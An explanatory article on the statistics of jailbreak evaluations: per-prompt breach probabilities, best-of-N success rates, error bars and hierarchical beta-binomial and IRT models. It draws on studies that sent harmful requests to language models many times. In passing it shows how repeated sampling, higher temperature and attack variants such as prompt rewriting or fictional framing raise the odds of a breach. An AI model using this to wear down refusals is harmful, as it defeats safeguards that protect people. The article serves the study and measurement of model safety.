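# Estimating Per-Prompt Breach Probabilities in Jailbreak Evaluations with Item Response Theory and Hierarchical Models

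## What is a per-prompt breach probability?

A jailbreak evaluation tests how often a language model complies with harmful requests that it should refuse. Language models generate text in reply to a prompt, and their developers train them to refuse requests for help with, say, fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a way of wording or altering such a request so that the model answers it anyway. Before releasing a model, developers test it with both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model gave undesirable responses to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models did. Academic groups use similar tests to compare attacks and defences.

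The result of a jailbreak evaluation is usually one percentage, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts in a list that the model failed to refuse. A per-prompt breach probability describes a single prompt instead. A *breach* is a response that, according to a judge, complies with a harmful request the model should have refused. The *judge* can be a person, a rule or a model. The *breach probability*, p, is the chance that one attempt with a given prompt, model, sampling setting and judge ends in a breach.

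### The data

An evaluator takes a list of harmful prompts, often from a public benchmark, and sends each one to the target model one or more times. Every response counts as one *attempt*, whether the evaluator sent the prompt unchanged or in a randomly varied form. The judge scores each attempt 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise.

Judges can differ a good deal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three. The first counted a response as a breach if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, and the third was a language model following written scoring instructions.

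With several models and repeated attempts, the scores form a table of models by prompts by repeats. Here is a small invented one, with five attempts in each cell:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Model Y | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

Model X has 2 breaches in 15 attempts (13%), and Model Y has 5 in 15 (33%). These percentages are *pooled rates*, which average all the breach scores across prompts and treat the prompts as interchangeable.

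Real tables vary widely in size. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations (a model at a particular sampling setting) on 3,150 prompts in ten languages, collecting ten responses per cell, or about 1.9 million in all. Most safety benchmarks typically test each prompt only once, as Larsen (2025) points out in *The Instability of Safety*.

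### Why a breach is a matter of chance

A language model builds its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Two responses to the same prompt can diverge after a few words, so that one ends as a refusal and the other as a breach.

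To measure how often the verdict changes, Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses. Some of these prompts changed only between refusal and partial compliance, so the figures overstate how often a clear refusal gave way to a clear breach. Even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label from one seed to another. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

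A low breach probability is easy to miss with one attempt. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B once each, and none of their three judges (a judge model, a classifier and a list of refusal phrases) found a breach. They then sent each request 100 times at their software's default temperature. The judge model found at least one breach for half of the requests. The classifier found one for 80%, and the phrase list for 100%, though some responses counted as breaches were incoherent. An informal check of the responses by hand put the share at about 42%.

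Because of the spread from 42% to 100%, the definition of p names the judge along with the prompt, the model and the sampling setting. A change in any of these can change p. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, similarly treat an attempt as one run of a whole pipeline. Chance can enter when the attacker varies the prompt, the model responds or the judge scores the response, and a single success probability covers all three sources.

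### From one attempt to many

The statistics start from the simplest random quantity there is. A variable has a *Bernoulli distribution* if it equals 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and the score of one attempt is such a variable. If n attempts are independent and share the same p, the number of breaches among them has a *binomial distribution*:

P(k breaches in n attempts) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

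Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts are breaches. For a prompt with p = 0.02 and 100 attempts, the formula gives a 13% chance of no breaches, a 27% chance of exactly one and a 27% chance of exactly two.

The case k = 0 matters most for safety. The chance that all N attempts are safe is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance grows quickly with N even when p is small. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, p = 0.01 and 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of a breach. The formula assumes that p is fixed and attempts are independent, which fails when an attacker rewrites the prompt in response to each refusal.

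Two summary rates for a whole benchmark follow. *ASR@1*, the usual attack success rate, is the share of prompts breached in a single attempt, and its expected value is the average of p over the prompts. *ASR@N* is the share of prompts breached at least once in N attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, obtain it by averaging the at-least-once formula over all the prompts:

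ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

The symbol E stands for the average over the prompts' breach probabilities. The formula raises each prompt's 1 − p to the power N and then averages the results. Averaging before applying the power usually gives a higher answer.

Published work sometimes conflates the two rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 responses per prompt in which to succeed, and the second had one. With 392 independent attempts, a prompt with p = 0.01 has a 98% chance of at least one breach. The two percentages estimate different quantities, so the difference between them cannot show which method is better.

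### Two benchmarks with the same average

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts. In case A, every prompt has p = 0.02. In case B, two prompts have p = 1, meaning the model complies every time, and the other 98 have p = 0. The average p is 0.02 in both cases, so both have an ASR@1 of 2%.

With 100 attempts per prompt, each prompt in case A has a 1 − 0.98^100 chance of at least one breach, so ASR@100 is about 87%. In case B, only the same two prompts are ever breached, so ASR@100 is still 2%. A developer could examine those two prompts and try to fix whatever is wrong there. In case A there is no small set of prompts to fix, and a patient attacker will get through on almost any prompt.

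One run of the benchmark would hardly distinguish the two cases, because case B always yields two breaches and case A averages two. A second run would help. In case B the same two prompts would cause breaches again, whereas in case A the new breaches would nearly always come from different prompts.

A and B are also the two extremes. For any fixed ASR@1, ASR@N is highest when all prompts share one value of p and lowest when every p is either 0 or 1. An ASR@1 of 2% is therefore compatible with any ASR@100 from 2% to 87%.

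Something similar happens with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 chat models, and repeated this under 49 different sampling settings. ASR@1 stayed near 20% in nearly all settings, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts breached at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperature lowered p for many prompts and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. This shifted the benchmark from something like case B towards something like case A, with little change in the average p.

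### Four meanings of "the distribution"

The phrase "the distribution of a prompt's failure probability" is ambiguous, which matters because different statistical models estimate different quantities. The table of Models X and Y helps distinguish the meanings.

For a single cell, such as Model X on Prompt 2, the phrase may simply mean p, the chance of a breach on one attempt. Each outcome is 0 or 1 and follows a Bernoulli distribution, which p describes completely. A plain binomial model estimates p from that cell alone as the share of attempts that were breaches, here 2 in 5, or 0.4. Larsen computed a similar share for every prompt, the fraction of 20 responses that fully complied. Those responses came from four temperatures, so each share estimates an average of four breach probabilities.

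The breach probabilities in a row form the *population distribution*, the spread across a benchmark's prompts for one model. In case A this distribution is a single spike at 0.02, and in case B it has 98% of its weight at 0 and 2% at 1. The pooled rate estimates only the distribution's mean. A *hierarchical model* also estimates its shape, by treating each prompt's p as a draw from the population distribution. That distribution is commonly modeled as a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1).

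The population can be the fixed list of prompts or a wider universe from which the list is a sample. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this distinction for AI benchmarks in general in *New Report* (February 2026), and expects more uncertainty in statements about the wider universe. NIST also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Its example is a pair of reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. Results on one task were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions than results on the other. This is a milder version of the contrast between cases B and A.

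A few attempts leave the breach probability p of a single cell uncertain. Model X had no breaches in five attempts at Prompt 1, but a prompt with p = 0.1 would also give that result 59% of the time. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty with two distributions. The *prior* describes which values of p are plausible before seeing the data, and the *posterior* is the prior updated by the data. Suppose for simplicity that p can only be 0 or 0.1, and that both are equally plausible at the start. Twenty attempts without a breach have probability 1 if p = 0 and 0.9^20 = 0.12 if p = 0.1, so the posterior probability that p = 0.1 after those attempts is 0.12 / 1.12, or about 11%. A single breach would have raised it to 100%, because breaches are impossible if p = 0.

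A hierarchical model produces a posterior for each prompt's p, using the estimated population distribution as the prior. More attempts narrow the posteriors but don't change the width of the true population distribution, which reflects real differences between prompts. In case A that width is zero, but an evaluator with five attempts per prompt would still be quite unsure of any single p.

Finally, one can read down a column to see how p for the same prompt varies across models. *Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for scoring exams, can describe this variation. It explains each response by a trait of the respondent, here a language model, and properties of the item, here a prompt. IRT works with *log-odds*, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit and equals 0 at p = 0.5. In the basic version that Zhang and colleagues build on, the log-odds of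 a safe response are a(θ − b), where θ is the model's robustness, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply safety rises with robustness. If a = 1 and b = 0, the breach probability is 27% for a model with θ = 1 and 5% for a model with θ = 3. Estimates of θ, a and b give a p for every cell of the table, and a Bayesian fit also gives a posterior distribution for each p.

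The same column-wise question arises for variants of an attack on one model. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one family of attacks in 36 settings against Mistral-7B, on 100 prompts. The best setting breached 81 prompts and the average setting about 16, but every prompt was breached by at least one setting. An IRT model can represent such differences only if the analyst adds a term for the setting, much as Zhang and colleagues added terms for language. The data would also need repeated responses for each prompt and setting. Maple and colleagues generated only one, so when a prompt was breached under one setting but not another, p may have differed between the settings, or the result may have differed by chance.

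## What does the pooled average hide, and when is it enough?

A pooled rate can stay the same while the breach probabilities of individual prompts change a great deal. This happened in the Llama 2 experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, where higher temperatures mainly raised the share of prompts breached at least once. The experiment began as a check on a paper by Huang and colleagues (2023), which had reported that chat models were more vulnerable under certain sampling settings. That paper allowed 392 responses per prompt, eight from each of 49 settings, so its high success rate could have come from the settings or just from the number of tries.

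To separate the two explanations, Chouldechova and colleagues kept the same MaliciousInstruct prompts but gave every setting the same number of tries, collecting about 240,000 responses per model. ASR@1 stayed near 20% at most settings in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. It rose more clearly with temperature in the 7-billion-parameter version, so the steady average is partly specific to the larger model.

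The at-least-once rate can rise while the average stays the same. Suppose a higher temperature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7 for one prompt and raises it from 0 to 0.02 for ten others. The average over the eleven prompts does not change. Within 49 attempts, the first prompt will still almost certainly yield a breach, but each of the other ten now has a 63% chance of yielding one. The expected number of breached prompts rises from one to more than seven.

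Extra tries can also make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 prompts, giving each method about 50 tries per prompt but the baseline of unaltered prompts only one. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline scored 31% and the best method 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the unaltered prompts 50 tries each, at temperature 2.0, 83% of the prompts produced a breach. Most of the 17 methods had scored below 60%, though the two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

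### Newer per-prompt data

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to current models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report newer data, though still from fairly small open-weight models. They sent each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, to five models 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. They also collected one response per request at temperature 0.

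| Model | Requests breached by the single response | Requests breached at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie in the single-response test but end up ten points apart. Angell and colleagues report that Llama looks safer than Qwen at small sample sizes but less safe after 1,000 responses per request.

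The last row also rules out anything like case A, where all prompts share one p. If every request had p = 0.003 for Olmo-3-7B, nearly all 313 would have produced a breach in 10,000 attempts. Instead, 82% produced none, and for any one request, zero breaches in that many attempts is good evidence that p is below about 0.0003. The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of attempts. With 10,000 attempts per request, even a judge that rarely errs will report some false breaches, so the right-hand column is probably somewhat too high.

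Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models, including GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts. Models that looked alike with three responses per prompt at temperature 0 differed when Broadwater collected 20 to 100 responses per prompt at each of three temperatures. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing underestimates risk. This is not quite right for the one-attempt failure rate, because more responses per prompt make the estimate steadier without changing its expected value. A gap between the shallow and deep results has to come from chance, from the higher temperatures or from counting prompts that fail at least once. Temperature plays some part. In a calibration run on one model, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1.0.

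### When are two rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that reports three-year survival under the standard treatment and two-year survival under a new one. Neither more patients nor a significance test would make that comparison valid.

To define the quantity, an evaluator has to specify what counts as a success, which population of harmful requests is of interest, and what the attacker may do, including the number of attempts, the sampling setting and access to the model. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model. A comparison then needs *conceptual coherence*, meaning that it makes sense to compare the two quantities at all, and *measurement validity*, meaning that the reported rates measure those quantities. Comparing a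 rate for the best of 392 responses with a rate for one response lacks conceptual coherence. A fairer test would have given the rival attack 392 tries as well, for instance by using the intermediate prompts it generates on the way to its final one.

Which attack does better can depend on how many tries each one gets. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B, one that repeatedly rewrites the request and one that wraps it in a fictional scenario. With up to 25 responses for rewriting and one for the fictional scenario, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the fictional scenario on 32%. When both had at most five, rewriting succeeded on 16% and the fictional scenario on 66%. The limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal, because they also cut the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack could run. They ran each version once, on 50 requests.

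### Verdicts that flip

The pooled average also hides how consistently a model responds to the same prompt. Of the four models Larsen tested, Qwen 3 8B refused most often, in 92.5% of responses, and Gemma 3 12B least often, in 78.5%. But Qwen 3 8B was less predictable, as its responses to the same prompt received more than one label for 27.7% of prompts, compared with 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label when partial compliance had its own label. The share falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as a breach, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe.

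Larsen also found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. When a single response was compared with the majority of five responses at the same temperature, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen concludes that single-response evaluations are unreliable and recommends at least three responses per prompt.

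That is sound advice for anyone who wants to label individual prompts, but the majority label is a crude target. A prompt that the model answers in 6 of 20 attempts has a majority label of "safe", although an attacker who kept retrying would soon get through. Errors on single prompts can also cancel out in the average, because some prompts look safer than they are and others look less safe. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of individual verdicts changed between repeated runs at temperature 0, but the changes nearly cancelled out. A summary score called the harm gap moved by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight runs per model.

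### Success as a distribution over attack variants

A pooled rate usually describes one version of an attack, although most attacks have several adjustable parts. Maple and colleagues propose that evaluators report results for all the variants they tested, along with two statistics. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) compares the best variant with the average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

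It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. *Union Coverage* (UC) is the share of prompts that at least one variant breached.

Maple and colleagues calculated VSM and UC for an attack in which a second model rewrites the request, following one of three templates for one, two or three rounds. Against Mistral-7B, the best of these nine variants reached 69% and the mean was 39.7%, so VSM = (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425. UC was 88%. The paper's other attack family had 36 variants. Against Llama-3.1-8B, its best rate was 17%, its mean was 2.7%, its VSM was 0.84 and its UC was 43%. A developer who looked only at the best variant would have missed 26 of the 43 vulnerable prompts.

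Both statistics depend on the list of variants. Adding a useless variant lowers the mean and so raises VSM, while adding any variant either raises UC or leaves it unchanged. UC is an at-least-once rate with one attempt per variant, so chance alone can make it large. If all 36 variants had been equally effective against Mistral-7B, each with their average 16% chance of success on every prompt, the probability of all 36 failing on a given prompt would have been 0.84^36, or 0.2%, and UC would still have been close to the observed 100%. The highest-scoring of these equal variants would have reached around 24% on 100 prompts by chance, for a VSM of about a third. The measured VSM was 0.80, and individual variants ranged from 0% to 81%, so the variants clearly did differ in effectiveness. The per-variant rates are better evidence of that than the UC of 100%.

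### Why repeats are not independent evidence

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 prompts to a model ten times each and finds 91 breaches in 1,000 responses, a pooled rate m of 0.091. The *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, has a textbook formula for proportions:

√(m(1 − m) / 1,000) = 0.009

The formula assumes 1,000 independent observations. But ten responses to one prompt have the same breach probability p, so their outcomes tend to agree, and the tenth adds less information about the pooled average than the first.

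The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly responses to the same prompt agree. For breach scores it is the variance of p across prompts divided by m(1 − m). It is 0 in case A, where all prompts share one p, and 1 in case B, where every p is 0 or 1. Write v for m(1 − m), the variance of a single score. The sum of n scores for one prompt has a variance made up of n terms equal to v, one for each score, and n(n − 1) terms equal to ρv, one for each ordered pair of scores. The total is nv(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Independent scores would give nv, so the true variance is larger by a factor called the *design effect*:

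design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With n = 10 and, say, ρ = 0.185, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.185 = 2.67. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.67, from 0.009 to 0.015, and the 95% interval widens from 7.3–10.9% to 6.2–12.0%. The 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 375 independent ones. In case B, the design effect would be 10, and they would be equivalent to only 100.

This calculation treats the 100 prompts as a sample from a wider population. If the claim concerns only these 100 prompts, differences between them add no error. The variance v = 0.083 splits into 0.015 for differences between prompts and 0.067 for chance variation within each prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these parts data variance and prediction variance. Only prediction variance matters for the fixed list, so the standard error is √(0.067 / 1,000) = 0.008. The textbook figure of 0.009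 is therefore slightly too large for a claim about these 100 prompts, though it is too small for a claim about the wider population.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors on 99 programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times under each of two prompts. The pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With corrected intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable. The median ρ was 0.74, because models mostly solved a problem every time or never. The same formula applies to jailbreak data, though ρ may be quite different.

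The simplest correction, which does not require ρ, is to average the repeats for each prompt and compute the standard error from the spread of those averages, as Miller (2024) advises in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In the example, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 100 prompt averages divided by √100.

Prompts can also come in related groups, such as one harmful request under several attack templates or in several languages. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for such data. These add a term for every pair of scores in the same group:

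SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/N²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here N is the total number of scores, s̄ is their average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores within a group. If scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For Anthropic models on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, Miller found a clustered error 1.9 times the naive one. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05. The software library *evalci* (2026) also accounts for this grouping, by resampling whole groups instead of single scores.

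Even clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes. An evaluator with 1,000 prompts built from five templates has this problem if the aim is to generalise to new templates. Clustering also does not account for choices made once for the whole evaluation, such as prompt wording, judge and temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the variance from these choices does not shrink as the number of items grows.

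### Error bars for small benchmarks

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed. This approximation is less reliable for safety tests, because they are often small and breaches are rare. For example, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B, once each, and observed no breaches. The textbook formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model were certain to refuse.

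Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two alternatives to CLT-based intervals for ungrouped data. For 0 breaches in 50, the Wilson interval, a classical formula for proportions, gives 0% to 7.1%, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior gives 0.05% to 7.0%. Both intervals include nonzero breach rates, so they are consistent with the breaches Nguyen and colleagues found when they repeated the requests.

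Bowyer and colleagues compared methods on 80,000 simulated small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. For grouped questions, clustered standard errors also failed. The only method that worked at every sample size was a Bayesian hierarchical model that gave each group its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. They generated the data from the same kind of model, which favours this method, but when they drew the true rates from a different prior, the hierarchical model generally still did no worse than the normal approximation.

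### When the pooled rate is enough

If the prompts are a random sample from the population that matters and the threat is a single attempt per request, the pooled rate is an unbiased estimate of the risk. Each score's expected value is its prompt's p, so the expected value of the average score is the population mean of p. This holds however much p varies between prompts, and even if repeats are correlated, because correlation affects only the standard error.

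For this threat, the spread of p doesn't affect the risk either. If 10,000 people each send one harmful request drawn at random from the population, every request has the same overall chance of a breach, which is the mean of p. With a mean of 0.02, the number of breaches will be about 200, with a standard deviation of 14, whether all requests in the population have p = 0.02 or 2% of them have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0.

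If every prompt has the same number of attempts and nothing else distinguishes the prompts in advance, the pooled rate also has the smallest variance of any unbiased weighted average of the scores. An evaluator can still compare models more precisely by testing them on the same prompts, which Miller calls a "free" reduction in variance. If two models each have a standard error of 0.015, the difference between their rates has a standard error of 0.021 when the prompts are different. When the prompts are the same and the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.015.

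The pooled average can be misleading when prompts get unequal numbers of attempts, which happens because many attack programs stop at the first breach. In case B, with two prompts at p = 1 and 98 at p = 0, a program that allows up to ten attempts per prompt would record 2 breaches in 982 attempts, or 0.2%, when the true mean is 2%. Averaging within each prompt first would restore the 2% here, but with intermediate values of p, early stopping biases those averages upwards. Giving every prompt the same number of attempts, fixed beforehand, is safer.

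Random sampling from the right population is the condition that benchmarks most often fail. In Larsen's list, about 112 of the 876 prompts concerned copyright, by a rough keyword count, and their compliance rate was 45.9%. They contribute almost 6 percentage points to the average, so a list with fewer of them would make the same model look safer. Some benchmark prompts are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten "political activities" prompts in the set by Chu and colleagues with the OpenAI usage policy that the set was meant to test. They found that compliance would clearly break the policy for one prompt, arguably break it for seven, and not break it for two.

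## How does a hierarchical model estimate each prompt's probability?

Suppose an evaluator sends each of 100 harmful prompts to one model ten times, and three of the prompts produce 0, 1 and 3 breaches respectively. The evaluator can estimate each prompt's breach probability p from such counts in three ways.

*No pooling* estimates each prompt's probability from its own attempts alone, so k breaches in n attempts give k/n, here 0, 0.10 and 0.30. These raw rates are unbiased but noisy, and any prompt that happened to have no breaches gets an estimate of zero. *Complete pooling* gives every prompt the pooled rate, which is less noisy but describes individual prompts well only if they are all alike, as in case A. *Partial pooling*, or shrinkage, moves each raw rate towards the average, and further when the prompt has fewer attempts.

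Results from other prompts show which values of p are common. If nearly every prompt on the benchmark has p below 0.05, then 3 breaches in 10 attempts are probably due in part to chance. This is less likely if many prompts have p near 0.3. A hierarchical model estimates how much p varies between prompts, which determines how far each estimate moves from the prompt's observed breach rate.

### The beta-binomial model

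The simplest hierarchical model for breach counts has two layers. The count for prompt i follows a binomial distribution with that prompt's own breach probability, and the breach probabilities follow a beta distribution across prompts:

k_i ~ Binomial(n, p_i)

p_i ~ Beta(α, β), with density p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The distribution's mean is α / (α + β). A larger sum α + β means the prompts are more alike, and the intraclass correlation ρ equals 1 / (α + β + 1). If α is below 1 and β is above 1, most prompts have p close to 0 and a few have much higher values. If both are below 1, the curve rises at both ends, which resembles case B.

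The next step is to estimate α and β. The evaluator never observes p_i, so the fit has to average over its possible values. For a prompt drawn at random, the chance of k breaches is the binomial probability multiplied by the beta density and integrated over p. The product contains p^(α + k − 1) · (1 − p)^(β + n − k − 1), which integrates to another beta function:

P(k) = C(n, k) · B(α + k, β + n − k) / B(α, β)

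This is the beta-binomial distribution. Multiplying P(k_i) over all prompts gives the marginal likelihood, which depends only on α and β. Software searches for the values of α and β that maximise it.

Fitting a beta distribution to the prompts' raw rates, k/n, exaggerates the differences between prompts. As Feng and colleagues point out, it treats those rates as exact, although part of their spread is chance. If α = 0.4, β = 4 and n = 10, the true breach probabilities have a variance of 0.015, while the raw rates have a variance of 0.022. A beta distribution with the mean and variance of the raw rates would have α = 0.25 and β = 2.5.

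With α and β in hand, Bayes' rule gives the posterior for a single prompt. Multiplying the beta density by the binomial likelihood produces the same powers of p and 1 − p as before, so the posterior is also a beta distribution:

p_i given k_i ~ Beta(α + k_i, β + n − k_i)

In effect, α and β add imaginary breaches and imaginary safe responses to the prompt's real ones. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the raw rate and the population mean:

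(α + k) / (α + β + n) = w · k/n + (1 − w) · α / (α + β), where w = n / (n + α + β)

If prompts have different numbers of attempts, n_i replaces n and everything else stays the same.

### An example with ten attempts per prompt

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. These values give a population mean of 0.091 and a ρ of 0.185, as in the earlier design-effect example. With ten attempts, w = 10 / 14.4 = 0.69, so each estimate moves about 31% of the way to the population mean.

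| Breaches in 10 attempts | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.028 | 0.000–0.150 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.007–0.288 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.091 | 0.236 | 0.064–0.477 |

The intervals are wide because ten attempts give little information about a single prompt, even when combined with data from the other 99. They are also calculated as if α and β were known. A fully Bayesian fit puts priors on α and β and averages over their plausible values, which usually widens the intervals a little.

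In this population, 59% of prompts would produce no breach in ten attempts. Some of these prompts are practically safe, while others avoided a breach by chance, and about 7% have p above 0.1. A prompt with no breaches in ten attempts has a 2.8% chance of a breach on the next attempt and about a 20% chance of at least one in the next ten.

Partial pooling is also more accurate on average. Over prompts drawn from this population, the root-mean-square error is 0.124 with complete pooling, 0.082 with no pooling and 0.068 with partial pooling. With only three attempts per prompt, no pooling becomes the least accurate method. Its error is 0.150, compared with 0.095 for partial pooling. These figures assume that the population model is correct.

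The posterior can also reduce the upward bias from attack programs that stop at the first breach. If that breach comes on the fourth attempt, the raw rate is 0.25, but the posterior is Beta(1.4, 7), with a mean of 0.17. The calculation does not need to include the stopping rule, because the probability of the observed sequence is p(1 − p)³ whether or not the evaluator had planned to stop there.

Posterior means are good estimates for single prompts, but as a set they are too close together. In the example, the true breach probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.124, the raw rates 0.148 and the posterior means 0.103. Counting the prompts whose posterior mean exceeds 0.3 would therefore tend to underestimate how many have a true probability above 0.3. A better method is to draw one value of p from every prompt's posterior, count how many exceed 0.3, and repeat this thousands of times.

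Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such draws in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* to study GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The model appeared to refuse most of the prompts more than 95% of the time. But there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time, a rate that a single run could not measure even if it revealed that the prompt fails.

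### Giving every prompt the same fixed prior

Kher and colleagues gave each prompt its own beta prior, fixed in advance, instead of estimating a population distribution, and left hierarchical pooling to future work. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, do much the same for mathematics benchmarks. By default, they use a uniform prior for every question, which is Beta(1, 1) for right-or-wrong answers. The posterior mean for k correct answers in N trials is then (k + 1) / (N + 2).

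Averaged over the benchmark, this becomes (N · average + 1) / (N + 2), which rises with the plain average and so ranks models in the same order. The Bayesian version adds an uncertainty estimate. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 trials per question on four mathematics competitions and compared rankings from fewer trials with the ranking from all 80. Ten trials were enough for a rank correlation above 0.90. Rankings by pass@k, the probability of at least one correct answer in k trials, needed more trials to stabilise. The comparison favours their method because the reference ranking was also based on average accuracy, which pass@k does not measure.

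A uniform prior on each prompt's probability biases the estimates more when breaches are rare. It in effect adds one imaginary breach and one imaginary safe response to every prompt. If 100 prompts produce no breaches in ten attempts each, the estimate for each prompt is 1/12, or 8.3%. After 1,000 attempts without a breach, the estimated benchmark average is therefore also 8.3%, with a 95% interval of about 6.8% to 9.8%. The interval is narrow because the calculation treats 100 identical guesses as independent information. A single uniform prior on the pooled rate, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small ungrouped benchmarks, adds only one imaginary breach in total.

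The same effect appears in real data. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, tested two small models on prompts that try to elicit JavaScript code with non-existent packages, collecting 25 responses per prompt. The attack's raw success rate was 4% for both models. Giving each prompt its own uniform prior raised the estimate to 7%.

A prior can also come from an older model's results. In a simulation by Hariri and colleagues with eight artificial models, a few trials of the old version improved the ranking when there were few trials of the new one. But with 16 old trials per question, the prior eventually made the ranking worse. Safety training could worsen this problem, because developers may have fixed the model's responses to precisely the prompts on which it used to fail.

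### Pooling prompts with similar wording

Llewellyn and colleagues were mainly interested in another kind of pooling, which groups similar prompts. Security benchmarks often contain many near-copies of one prompt, which are likely to fail together. They found these groups by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and clustering the embeddings. All prompts in a cluster share one success probability with a uniform prior.

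The number of clusters is unknown, so the method tries every value from one up to the number of prompts. It computes how well the clusters for each value fit the observed counts and gives more weight to values that fit better. The overall estimate averages over clusters rather than prompts, so twenty near-copies together count as much as one unusual prompt.

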